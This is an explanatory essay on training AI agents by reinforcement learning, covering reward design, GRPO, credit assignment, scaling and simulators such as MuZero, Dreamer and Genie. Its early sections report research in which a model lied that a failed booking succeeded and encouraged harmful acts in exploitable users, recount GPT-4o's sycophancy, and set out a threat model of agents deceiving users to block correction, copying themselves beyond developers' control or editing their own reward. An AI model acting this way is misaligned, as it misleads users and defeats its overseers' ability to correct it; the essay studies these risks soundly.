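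Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) sought this generality from the start. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, they contrasted their search for a widely useful rule with methods that adapt a reward or another component to one particular environment. DiscoRL takes the reward as given, so it might help the fitness agent learn plan A in fewer attempts, but it would not reveal that the user is tired.

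### When users are satisfied with the wrong thing

Suppose the fitness assistant also has a plan C, in which it praises the user warmly and sets targets they already meet. The user's steps and sleep stay the same, but they enjoy the praise and rate the assistant 9 out of 10.

If the reward includes only steps and sleep, plan C earns 0 and plan B always earns at least 0.3, so the agent never settles on plan C however much the user likes it. But the reward network that Silver and Sutton propose also takes in the agent's conversations with the user. Suppose it can reward a friendly conversation, on which plan C scores +1 and the others 0. With weights of 0.2 on steps, 0.2 on sleep and 0.6 on friendliness, the plans earn:

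- plan A: 0.20 − 0.16 + 0 = 0.04
- plan B: 0.10 + 0.06 + 0 = 0.16
- plan C: 0 + 0 + 0.60 = 0.60

The outer process moves towards weights like these because they raise the user's rating from 7 to 9. Both levels work correctly, but the user gets no fitter. A developer can prevent this by keeping the conversation out of the reward, but then the assistant cannot learn that a user finds its messages rude. Alternatively, the outer goal could include a result that praise does not affect, such as how long the user takes to walk a fixed distance, measured every three months.

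Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that agents do learn plans like this. They trained a language model on approval from users simulated by other language models. In one task, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. Users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip. In a simulated therapy task, it learned to encourage drug use and violence when users rated encouragement more highly.

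The therapy result held even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else, so its average behaviour across all users would hardly have changed. Adding safety examples to the training data reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. Filtering out harmful conversations with another language model worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The experiment shows that a model can learn to identify a small exploitable group without anyone pointing it out. It doesn't measure how common such users are, because Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users to be exploitable.

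Something similar happened with a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

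Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users' response. The release began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

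In this case OpenAI's staff acted as the outer process, choosing the rewards and deciding whether the result was good enough. The user trial could not independently check the thumbs-up reward, because it also measured whether users liked the answers. The testers' doubts were better evidence on this point, because the testers were comparing the model's behaviour with a standard of how it should behave.

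OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the buttons. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help with advice that users come to regret, but not with plan C if the user never finds out that their fitness has stayed the same.

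### Can users correct a bad reward in time?

Silver and Sutton argue that trial and error can often correct a misaligned reward gradually. If an agent were maximising paperclip production, for example, signs of human concern could lead to a change in its reward before it used up all of the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when someone games the system or neglects long-term well-being.

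Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make reinforcement learning agents safe, replied in April 2025 that letting user feedback adjust the reward would fail with a sufficiently capable agent. He understands the proposal as a small learning system inside the reward function that uses the user's approval to weight perhaps a hundred measurements. He acknowledges that the essay describes it vaguely and that he may have misread it.

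His central objection is that adjusting the weights is useless if every available setting is dangerous. He calls the range of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit". For example, a powerful agent rewarded for a user's fitness could get the most reward by forcing them to exercise constantly. Shifting the weight from fitness to sleep would give it a reason to sedate them, and penalising signs of distress would give it a reason to hide those signs. In each case the agent does what the reward specifies, and the user's welfare matters only where it affects the measurements.

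Byrnes expects this indifference by default in agents whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning. Most people have innate social drives, and language models pick up considerate behaviour from human text, but an agent trained on heart rates and step counts gets neither. His objection therefore applies more to Ineffable Intelligence's plan to avoid human data than to agents that start as language models and get a modest amount of reinforcement learning.

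He also argues that a capable agent may resist correction. The fitness example shows why. By the original weights, plan A earns 0.82 a day. If the user complains and the weights change, the agent will switch to plan B, which earns only 0.48 by the original weights. For an agent that plans ahead using those weights, a complaint would therefore mean losing 0.34 a day, or 34 over a hundred days. If the agent can prevent the complaint, perhaps by telling the user that poor sleep is normal at first, it will earn more by doing so. Byrnes's own examples are more extreme, such as an agent that hides its intentions while copying itself to computers beyond its developers' control.

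Correcting the reward might also fail to correct the agent's behavior. Many agents plan with a learned value function, which can be wrong in situations the agent has never met. Normally the next reward corrects the error. But if the error leads the agent to escape or edit its own reward function, that reward comes too late to prevent the damage.

The case for correction depends on several assumptions. At least one reward in the available range must produce acceptable behaviour. Users must notice the harm while it is still reversible, and their feedback must reflect it. The agent must also not interfere with the feedback or the update process. These assumptions are reasonable for an assistant that only suggests walks, because a tired user notices within days and can ignore the advice. They are much less reasonable for an agent that recommends medicines with side effects that appear years later.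 In the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI could restore the old model within days, and the model did nothing to prevent it. But users' early feedback was favourable, which delayed the correction.

Byrnes's argument also makes demanding assumptions. The agent must be able to plan over long periods, foresee and prevent a correction, and act freely enough to control people or evade its developers. The claim that every reward in the range is dangerous is the hardest to support, because examples of bad rewards cannot rule out a good one. The range may also be wider than he supposes, since a neural network can compute much more than a weighted sum. Byrnes thinks a safe reward function probably exists, but he objects that nobody knows how to write one and that the essay gives no reason to expect user feedback to find it.

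The two sides agree about less capable agents. Byrnes expects that the usual cycle of noticing bad behaviour, changing the reward and retraining will keep working for quite a while and produce impressive, profitable systems. A record of successful corrections can't settle the disagreement, because both sides predict it. Agents with both a reason and an opportunity to keep users from complaining would provide more informative evidence. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant concealed its failures in two-turn conversations, so such concealment doesn't require a long-term plan. But the assistant was only seeking approval, and had no way to stop its developers from changing the reward.

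Rewarding an agent only for near-term results would reduce its incentive to resist correction. An agent rewarded only for the next hour gains nothing by preventing a correction next week. Byrnes points out that this gives up long-term planning, one of the main attractions of the agents that Silver and Sutton describe. The fitness assistant could still learn which walk suits a user today, but a person would have to plan the next six months.

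## Learning from sparse and delayed outcomes

An agent that repairs a program may take hundreds of actions before it runs the final tests, and its only reward may be a pass or fail. Training has to use that result to adjust the probability of every action that led to it. The usual method is crude because it treats all the actions in an attempt alike.

### The policy gradient

Let θ stand for the agent's weights and τ (tau) for one possible course of an attempt, with all its actions and observations. The average reward is

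J(θ) = Σ P(τ) R(τ)

where P(τ) is the probability of that course and R(τ) is its reward. The sum runs over every possible course, which is far too many to calculate. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the direction in which J rises fastest is

∇J = Σ P(τ) R(τ) ∇ log P(τ)

This is an average over attempts, and a developer can estimate it by letting the agent make a few of them.

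P(τ) is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and the environment's responses. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on the agent's weights. This leaves Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ), the expression in the update given earlier. The agent can therefore learn from a test suite without anyone modelling how the software works.

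The earlier update also subtracts a baseline b from the reward. A good baseline makes the individual estimates less noisy. Subtracting a fixed number from every reward leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible courses always add up to 1 and ∇ log P(τ) therefore averages to zero.

### One group-relative update

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, takes its baseline from other attempts at the same task. The agent makes a group of attempts, and each one receives an advantage, a score relative to the group. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give the formula as

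Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

where rᵢ is the reward of attempt i and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose a coding agent makes eight attempts at a repair and two pass the tests. The calculation is:

- mean reward: 2/8 = 0.25
- standard deviation: √[(2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8] = 0.433
- advantage of each passing attempt: 0.75/0.433 = +1.73
- advantage of each failing attempt: −0.25/0.433 = −0.58

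Training then raises the probability of every token in the two passing attempts, with a weight of 1.73, and lowers the probability of every token in the six failures, with a weight of 0.58.

Generating attempts takes a lot of computation, so developers often make several updates from the same group. To keep a lucky group from changing the policy too much, GRPO limits how far each token's probability can move. If the limit is 20% and a token had a probability of 0.30 when the agent wrote it, a passing attempt no longer raises that probability once it reaches 0.36.

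Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. If only one of the eight attempts had passed, its advantage would have been 2.65. However, Khatri and colleagues compared three ways of scaling the advantages, including no scaling, and found similar performance.

### When every attempt fails

Like the sixteen failed attempts described earlier, a group of eight failures teaches the agent nothing, because every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0. The same happens if all eight pass. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of n attempts contains both a pass and a failure is

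1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate | Useful groups of 8 | Useful groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 3% | 22% | 86% |
| 25% | 90% | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 99% | nearly 100% |

Developers choose training tasks partly by how often the agent already solves them. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered the views of 18 people at AI laboratories and companies that build training environments. Several wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested mixing tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because practising on the easier tasks may enable the agent to solve the hardest ones. Once the agent solves a task about 70% of the time, the developer might replace it with a harder one. A task that the agent never solves may be impossible, so a person should solve it first.

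Small changes to a task can bring its difficulty into the range useful for training. *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) describes a calendar environment in which agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the instructions named the exact calendar, and about 40% when they described it in ordinary language. A developer could start training with exact names and switch to descriptions later.

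Starting from a capable base model, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did, helps for the same reason. If imitation raises an agent's success rate from 0.1% to 3%, the share of groups of 64 attempts that are useful rises from 6% to 86%. For work that people seldom write down step by step, developers add a stage called mid-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word in text that resembles the agent's future work.

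### Which action deserves the credit?

Even a useful group does not show which actions caused the success, which is known as the credit assignment problem. Suppose four of the eight repair attempts begin by opening the project's README file, which has no effect on the outcome. If one of these four passes and three fail, the total push on that habit is 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding. But if both passing attempts include the habit, the push is 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58 = 2.3, and training reinforces a useless habit. The chance of this is about 21%. It is equally likely that neither passing attempt includes the habit, in which case training discourages it.

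Over many groups, these accidents cancel out, so credit assignment adds noise but doesn't push the policy in a consistently wrong direction. However, a longer task has more irrelevant actions and needs more attempts to average them out. In an October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Karpathy called reinforcement learning "terrible" for this reason. An agent may try several wrong approaches before it solves a problem, and training then makes all of them more likely. A person would review the attempt and pick out the parts that went well.

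Giving every token equal weight also causes a problem, because long attempts then influence training more than short ones. Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Axis Policy Optimization for LLM Agents*, measured this in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The longest quarter of the attempts received 60.3% of the total weight. Failures were often much longer than successes, so a failed attempt often influenced training more than a successful one.

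Zhuang and colleagues gave each attempt equal weight and, within an attempt, gave more weight to actions with distinctive consequences. To find these actions, their method samples an alternative action and uses the model to estimate how probable the environment's actual response would have been after the real action and after the alternative. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the real action scores 2 × 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 1.5. If the response is equally likely either way, the score is 1. With both changes, the success rate of a model with 1.5 billion weights rose from 72.9% to 85.6%. But distinctive consequences are not always important, since deleting a file produces a distinctive response whether or not it helps.

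### Learning before the outcome arrives

Temporal-difference learning assigns credit by comparing predictions made at different moments. Its basic update is

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where V(s) is the estimated value of the present situation, s′ is the next situation, r is the reward in between, and α is the step size.

Suppose the repair agent has learned that the starting point is worth 0.40 and that having the faulty file open is worth 0.80. It opens the file and receives no reward. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the term in brackets is

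0 + 0.9 × 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.32

so the value of the starting point rises to 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.432. The agent has learned something before running a single test. The difference of 0.32 can also serve as the advantage of opening that file. If a different file led to a situation worth 0.30, opening it would have an advantage of 0.9 × 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.13. Two actions in the same attempt can therefore receive opposite pushes, which GRPO's single score does not allow.

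Temporal-difference learning depends on good value estimates, which take time to form. When all the values start at zero, the first success changes only the value of the last situation before the reward. In the basic version of the method, each repeat of the route extends this change back by one step. An inaccurate value function can also consistently assign credit to the wrong action, and averaging doesn't correct this error.

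Most language model training now uses no value function. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) says that developers have tried value functions on language models and found that simple methods like GRPO do better. Zhuang and colleagues got more mixed results when they compared GRPO with PPO, an older method that trains a value function alongside the policy. With the smaller model, GRPO scored 72.9% and PPO 54.5%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO scored 80.5% and GRPO 77.7%, but that gap is within the variation between runs. A value function may become more useful as models get better at judging their own situation.

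### Trying something different

No method of assigning credit helps with an action the agent never tries. If the best repair uses an approach that the policy chooses once in a thousand attempts, 64 attempts will probably not include it. Training then reinforces a worse approach that sometimes works and makes the better one even rarer. Exploration means trying actions that do not currently look best, which risks failures the agent could have avoided.

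Agents explore mainly by choosing actions at random, with probabilities set by their policy. Developers can add a bonus for unfamiliar actions, like the one that made the simulated bird search its corridors in turn. They can also keep rare choices from disappearing by loosening the limit on how much an update can raise a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 60% can rise to 72%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Khatri and colleagues therefore used a looser limit for increases than for decreases, a common way to keep a model's answers varied.

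Training still tends to narrow what an agent tries. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Across 240 questions, with up to 16 answers to each, the model used an average of 3.24 distinct approaches per question before training and 2.66 afterwards. On one programming question, the original model used three approaches, while all 16 answers from the trained model used the same one. This is efficient if the approach is right, but it leaves fewer alternatives to learn from in later training.

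Language models have so far avoided much of the exploration problem because human text already contains so many approaches. *How Can LLM RL Work* describes exploration as far from solved. Developers mostly respond by adding human data that covers the missing behaviour, which brings back some of the dependence on people that learning from experience was meant to reduce.

### The objection from information

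Karpathy compared reinforcement learning to "sucking supervision through a straw", since an agent may work for minutes and receive one number. Information theory gives this complaint a precise form. A pass-or-fail result with success probability p carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is 1 bit when p is 50% and about 0.08 bits when p is 1%, because the agent nearly always fails and one more failure is hardly news.

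In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared learning from delayed outcomes with next-word prediction. A model learning from text receives a correction at every token, which provides about 3 bits of information for most of its training. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it learns whether its answer was right, so it receives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For agent tasks that need a million tokens, it receives a hundred times less information per token.

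Dwarkesh Patel argues that if each tenfold improvement in success rate takes about the same amount of computing, an agent that starts at one success in 100,000 spends most of its training succeeding so rarely that the results give it almost no information. It therefore needs imitation to reach a reasonable success rate first. In his interview with Karpathy, Patel also pointed out that people learn much more from experience than such an agent does. Someone who runs a business for ten years learns a great deal, and very little of it comes from finding out at the end whether the business succeeded.

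These are upper limits on what an agent could learn from its rewards, and the comparison assumes that all bits are equally useful. Ord acknowledges that a model gains little from predicting the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. *How Can LLM RL Work* mainly replies that most of the information in text is irrelevant to the task, while every pass or fail concerns exactly what the developer wants. As evidence, the essay says that reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten updates, and that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well, even though imitation supplies a correction at every token.

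The experiment by Cheng and colleagues supports the reply. They ran 200 updates, each using 16 answers to each of 512 problems, so the model received about 1.6 million results. At one bit each, those results contain at most 200 kilobytes of information. By Ord's estimate, half a million tokens of ordinary text, or about four novels, would supply as much. The training clearly improved the model's mathematics, which training on four novels would not have done.

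But the reply works only for agents that are already capable. A few bits of relevant information can teach a model to use a habit it has picked up from text but seldom uses, such as checking its answers, but can't teach it a language. *How Can LLM RL Work* accepts this limit and uses it to explain why older agents that started from nothing needed enormous numbers of games. The limit is a serious obstacle to Ineffable Intelligence's plan to do without human data, unless its agents learn from much more than their rewards.

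Ord expects the shortage of information to limit the range of tasks an agent can do more than its skill at any one of them. Reinforcement learning made DeepMind's early agents superhuman at single Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. If Ord is right, an agent may become excellent at the tasks it trains on but improve much less at the thousands of others that people want done.

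### Learning from what happens along the way

The one-bit limit applies to the reward, but an agent observes much more. A failed test comes with an error message, often hundreds of words long. Under GRPO, the agent can read the message and respond to it, but it isn't trained to predict or explain the message. A value function uses some of this information, because each observation can change the estimate of success. Written feedback uses more. For example, feedback from Bi-NAC's critic could explain why an agent's first answer was wrong, which a score of zero doesn't show.

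Meta's 2025 study of "early experience" trained agents on the consequences of their own actions, without rewards. At each step of an expert demonstration, the agent proposed alternatives to the expert's action, carried them out and recorded the results. In one version of the training, the agent learned to predict these results. In the other, it explained in writing why the expert's action had led to a better result than the alternatives, then trained on that explanation. For example, if the expert opens the faulty file and the agent instead tries to run a program that is not installed, the agent learns something about its environment from the error message, even though nobody scored the attempt.

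Both versions beat ordinary imitation across eight environments, and they gave later reinforcement learning a better starting point. They also address Patel's example, since much of what a business owner learns is how customers and suppliers respond. However, an agent can't learn which consequences are desirable just by predicting them. In Meta's study, the agents learned this from the experts, so the method got more out of human data but didn't replace it. An agent with no demonstrations can learn about its environment through prediction, but it still needs a reward to define its goal.

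### What more computing buys

If each attempt yields little, developers can make more attempts. Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) measuring how far this helps. They found that the success rate on unseen problems follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ]

Here C is the compute used, R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. As an example, A is 0.61, the fitted ceiling for their best method, and the other values are invented, with R₀ at 0.20, B at 1 and C_mid at 10,000 GPU-hours. The success rate is then 0.41 after 10,000 GPU-hours, 0.51 after 30,000 and 0.57 after 90,000, so the first tripling of compute adds 10 percentage points and the second adds 6.

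Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. Most changes to the method affected how fast the model approached its performance ceiling, but a few moved the ceiling itself. Computing the model's final output at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, because the software that generated the answers and the software that trained on them had been computing slightly different probabilities. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so a developer who compares methods only in short runs may choose the wrong one.

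A larger model helped most, overtaking the 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), which has since added Khatri and colleagues' results. These curves come mainly from mathematics. Cheng and colleagues found that the reliability of such forecasts varies with the training data and the subject being tested.

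The best-known pessimistic estimate comes from Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, which uses charts OpenAI published for its reasoning models o1 and o3. On the AIME mathematics competition, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%. Letting the model think for 100 times as long raised it from about 20% to 80%. At these rates, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would require 10,000 times as much of it.

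Ord argued that the early gains from reinforcement learning took very little computing. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, for example, used only 3.75% as much computing as its earlier training on text. Once the two use equal amounts, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before further increases became too expensive.

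One-bit rewards alone do not explain such slow growth, because if each attempt were 10,000 times less informative than text, the agent would start out worse but still improve at the same rate with each doubling of compute. Longer attempts could explain part of the slow growth. If the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far, 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many attempts.

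Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questioned both Ord's estimate and its consequences. Ord had read the slopes from a few points on charts without full scales, and better training methods can change those slopes. Khatri and colleagues' method improved more than twice as steeply as standard GRPO, although it was tested at a much smaller scale than o1 and o3. Long thinking also gets cheaper over time. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens with one OpenAI model in April 2025 and 5 million with another that December, at about a third of the cost. Ord's figure of 10,000 therefore describes two early models better than reinforcement learning in general. Models have improved greatly since those two, but the large laboratories publish too little to show how much of that came from reinforcement learning.

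### The price of a task

More computing power helps only if the agent has suitable tasks to attempt. Each task needs instructions, an environment and a way to grade the result, and people still do much of this work. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task, with rare software tasks reaching $20,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that a copy of a website for agents to practise on costs about $20,000, and that OpenAI had bought hundreds. One interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack. Laboratories pay four to five times as much for exclusive access.

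Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argued that even these prices are reasonable. They assumed 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens:

64 × 0.5 × $15 = $480

In an example from Mechanize, a company that sells training tasks, a laboratory spends $2,400 on computing to use one task in five training runs. Choosing a badly made task to save a few hundred dollars would therefore waste more than it saves. Mechanize benefits if laboratories accept this argument, and its calculation uses the price customers pay for tokens, which may be well above what a laboratory pays to produce them. But the argument does not depend on the exact figure, since a faulty task wastes all the computing spent on it.

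Demand for environments has created an industry to supply them. SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies selling environments, and one of them, Bespoke Labs, raised $40 million in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. That is still small compared with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026.

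Barber and Denain's interviewees described the main bottleneck as producing more tasks without lowering their quality, and money does not remove it. Experts are fairly easy to find, but it is hard to check their work and to make sure they don't hand it to a language model. Quality is also a problem in copies of websites. One researcher said many are hastily written and full of bugs, so an agent that practises on them learns little it can use on the real site.

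## Training in a simulator

An agent that learns from occasional successes needs an enormous number of attempts, and few developers can run them all in the real world. Most of agents' training experience so far has therefore come from simulators, programs that stand in for the real environment during training.

Suppose a task takes ten minutes and the agent needs a million attempts. One real machine working day and night would take

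1,000,000 × 10 minutes = 10,000,000 minutes, or about 19 years

Ten thousand simulated machines making 100 ten-minute attempts each would finish in about 17 hours, or in 1 hour 40 minutes if the simulator runs ten times faster than real time. A developer could buy 10,000 real machines instead, but someone would have to maintain them and put everything back in place after each attempt. At two minutes each, the million resets alone would take about 33,000 hours of work.

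OpenAI Five, a program that beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in 2019, learned from about 45,000 years of play in ten months.

Resetting also helps methods like GRPO, which compare several attempts at the same task and so need each attempt to start from the same situation. A simulator can restore any saved moment exactly, even one halfway through an attempt, so a developer can try two different actions from the same point and compare the results. Mistakes in a simulator also do no real damage, whereas an agent practising on a real mailbox can't take back an email it has sent, and a real robot that falls down the stairs can break something.

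Simulators differ in how they determine what happens next. People can write the rules by hand, a network can learn them from data, or a language model can generate the environment's responses during the interaction.

### Rules and physics written by hand

In a board game, a few pages of code reproduce the environment perfectly, which is how AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games. For a robot, the code has to approximate physics. The simulator adds up the forces on each part of the robot and moves time forward in small steps:

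new velocity = velocity + (force / mass) × Δt

new position = position + new velocity × Δt

If a force of 4 newtons pushes a 2-kilogram box for one time step of 0.005 seconds, the box speeds up by 0.01 metres per second and moves an extra 0.05 millimetres. A ten-minute attempt takes 120,000 steps. Joints and collisions make the calculation harder, but a graphics chip can run it for thousands of robots at once.

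In 2021, researchers at ETH Zurich and Nvidia used this method to train a four-legged robot to walk, simulating 4,096 copies of it on a single chip. The robot learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about twenty, and the policy also worked on the real machine. The reward was based on several measurements, including how closely the robot matched its commanded speed, with penalties for wasted effort and collisions. The simulator has exact values for every speed and contact force, so it can calculate this reward without cameras or a human judge. People supplied the physics, the description of the robot's body and the choice of what to reward, but no recordings of walking.

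According to *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot learning, training in simulators developed alongside training on physical robots from about 2015 and did not replace it. Domain randomisation, a technique from that period, varies the appearance and physics of the simulated world so that a policy cannot depend on any one version of them.

Hand-written rules can also generate variety. DeepMind's XLand (2021) combined simple 3D landscapes, objects and goals into about 700,000 games. People wrote the building blocks, and the program checked whether each goal was met. After training on many of these games, agents could play some they had not seen before, including versions of hide and seek. XLand partly addressed the complaint that simulated agents master only one closed problem, though all of its games took place in the same simple kind of world.

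Websites and office software can have hand-written simulators too. A developer builds a working copy of an online shop with its own database and asks the agent to order a blue kettle. A program then gives a reward of 1 if the database contains the right order. The rules are exact for the copy, but the developer has to write every feature the agent might need, so good copies are expensive.

### World models: learning the rules from data

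Nobody can write down the rules of every environment. A world model learns them from recorded experience instead. Its basic training objective resembles next-word prediction, with the agent's action added to what the model is given:

minimise −Σₜ log p(oₜ₊₁, rₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

Here oₜ₊₁ and rₜ₊₁ are the observation and reward that followed action aₜ, and hₜ is again everything the agent had observed before that action. Once trained, the model can also predict what would follow from actions that nobody took.

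Predicting every detail is often wasteful, since a cloud drifting across the screen makes no difference to a racing game. DeepMind's MuZero, published in *Nature* in 2020, predicts only what matters for choosing a move. It consists of three learned functions:

- The first turns the observations so far into an internal state, a list of numbers with no set meaning.
- The second takes an internal state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next internal state.
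- The third takes an internal state and predicts which moves are promising and how much reward is still to come.

To train them, MuZero picks a moment from a game it has played and follows the actions it took for the next five steps. The loss is the sum of the errors at each step:

L = Σₖ (reward error + value error + move error), with k running from 0 to 5

The target rewards and values come from the game, while the target moves come from the results of a search, as in AlphaGo Zero. The loss does not require the internal state to resemble the screen.

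MuZero plans by trying out sequences of actions in the model. Suppose γ is 0.9. The model predicts that moving left earns 1 point now and leads to a state worth 2, while moving right earns nothing now and leads to a state worth 5. The two moves are then worth

- left: 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8
- right: 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5

The search explores the more promising branch more often and more deeply. MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games.

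MuZero had to learn the rules it used to look ahead, whereas AlphaZero's search used the real rules. MuZero still equalled AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was about 20 times that of a professional games tester, counting only points above the score of random play. MuZero used no human games, but it could not have learned the rules without the real game programs, which supplied its experience, the legal moves and the score.

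The Dreamer series, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, uses a world model differently. MuZero searches each time it has to choose an action. Dreamer trains its policy inside the model beforehand, then acts without searching. Leaving out the weights on each term, the loss for its world model at one step is roughly

L = −log p(oₜ | zₜ) − log p(rₜ | zₜ) + KL[q(zₜ | past, oₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | past)]

where zₜ is a compact description of the situation. The first two terms are low if the description is good enough to reconstruct the image and the reward. The last term compares the description the model makes after seeing the image (q) with its guess beforehand (p). KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are. When this term is small, the model can continue without images, because its guesses are nearly as good as its descriptions.

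Training in the model, which Hafner calls imagination, then works as follows:

1. The agent acts in the real environment, and its experience goes into a store.
2. The world model trains on samples from the store.
3. Starting from a stored moment, the policy acts inside the model for about 15 steps, and the model predicts each reward.
4. A value function estimates the rewards beyond the last step, and an update makes the better actions more likely.

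The imagined steps need no contact with the environment, so one real step can support many updates.

The third version, DreamerV3, handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings, as Hafner and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025. It was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data. To find a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make tools, mine iron and dig deep underground. The agent received a point the first time it reached each of 12 milestones in an episode, so people supplied the order of the milestones but no examples of how to reach them. The researchers made blocks easier to break and trained the agent for 100 million steps in the game.

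World models can also make learning on real machines practical. In 2022, Hafner and several colleagues ran Dreamer on a four-legged robot that started on its back. Without a simulator, the robot learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour. Learning to walk on simulated flat ground had taken only four minutes, but that used 4,096 simulated copies of a robot instead of one real one.

Dreamer 4 (September 2025) learned to play Minecraft without practising in the game. Its world model learned from 2,541 hours of recorded play by people OpenAI had paid. The policy first imitated the recordings, then improved by reinforcement learning inside the world model. Another part of the network, trained on events labelled in the recordings, supplied the reward. When Hafner and colleagues tested the agent in the real game, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% of its attempts and found a diamond in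 0.7%. Finding a diamond takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, so even that low rate is striking for an agent that had never played.

DreamerV3 learned Minecraft without human play but needed a great deal of access to the game, while Dreamer 4 trained on 2,541 hours of recorded human play without access to the game. Dreamer 4's approach suits a robot or a factory, where a developer may have recordings but can't let an untrained agent practise. With actions recorded for only 100 of those hours, Dreamer 4's model learned to predict the effects of actions nearly as well as it did with actions recorded for all of them, so much of the training data could be ordinary video.

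### Generated 3D worlds

Google DeepMind's Genie is a family of world models that generate interactive environments. The first version learned from videos of platform games with no record of which buttons the players had pressed, so it inferred a small set of possible actions from the changes between frames. Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates a 3D world from a written description and renders it at 24 frames per second as a person or an agent moves through it. The world stays consistent for a few minutes. If the agent paints a mark on a wall, walks away and comes back, the mark is usually still there, even though Genie 3 doesn't store a 3D model of the wall.

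Genie gives an agent a place to act but no goal or score. Google DeepMind has used other models to supply these, as in its work on SIMA, an agent that follows written instructions in commercial video games. SIMA sees only the screen and controls a virtual keyboard and mouse, so it can move to a new game without special access to the program. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a second version built around one of the company's Gemini language models, which lets the agent reason about a goal and talk to the player as well as carry out commands.

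SIMA 2 first learned from human demonstrations, labelled partly by people and partly by Gemini. On DeepMind's tests, the first SIMA succeeded 31% of the time, SIMA 2 about twice as often, and people 71% of the time. SIMA 2 could also follow instructions in games it had not trained on, including the Viking survival game ASKA.

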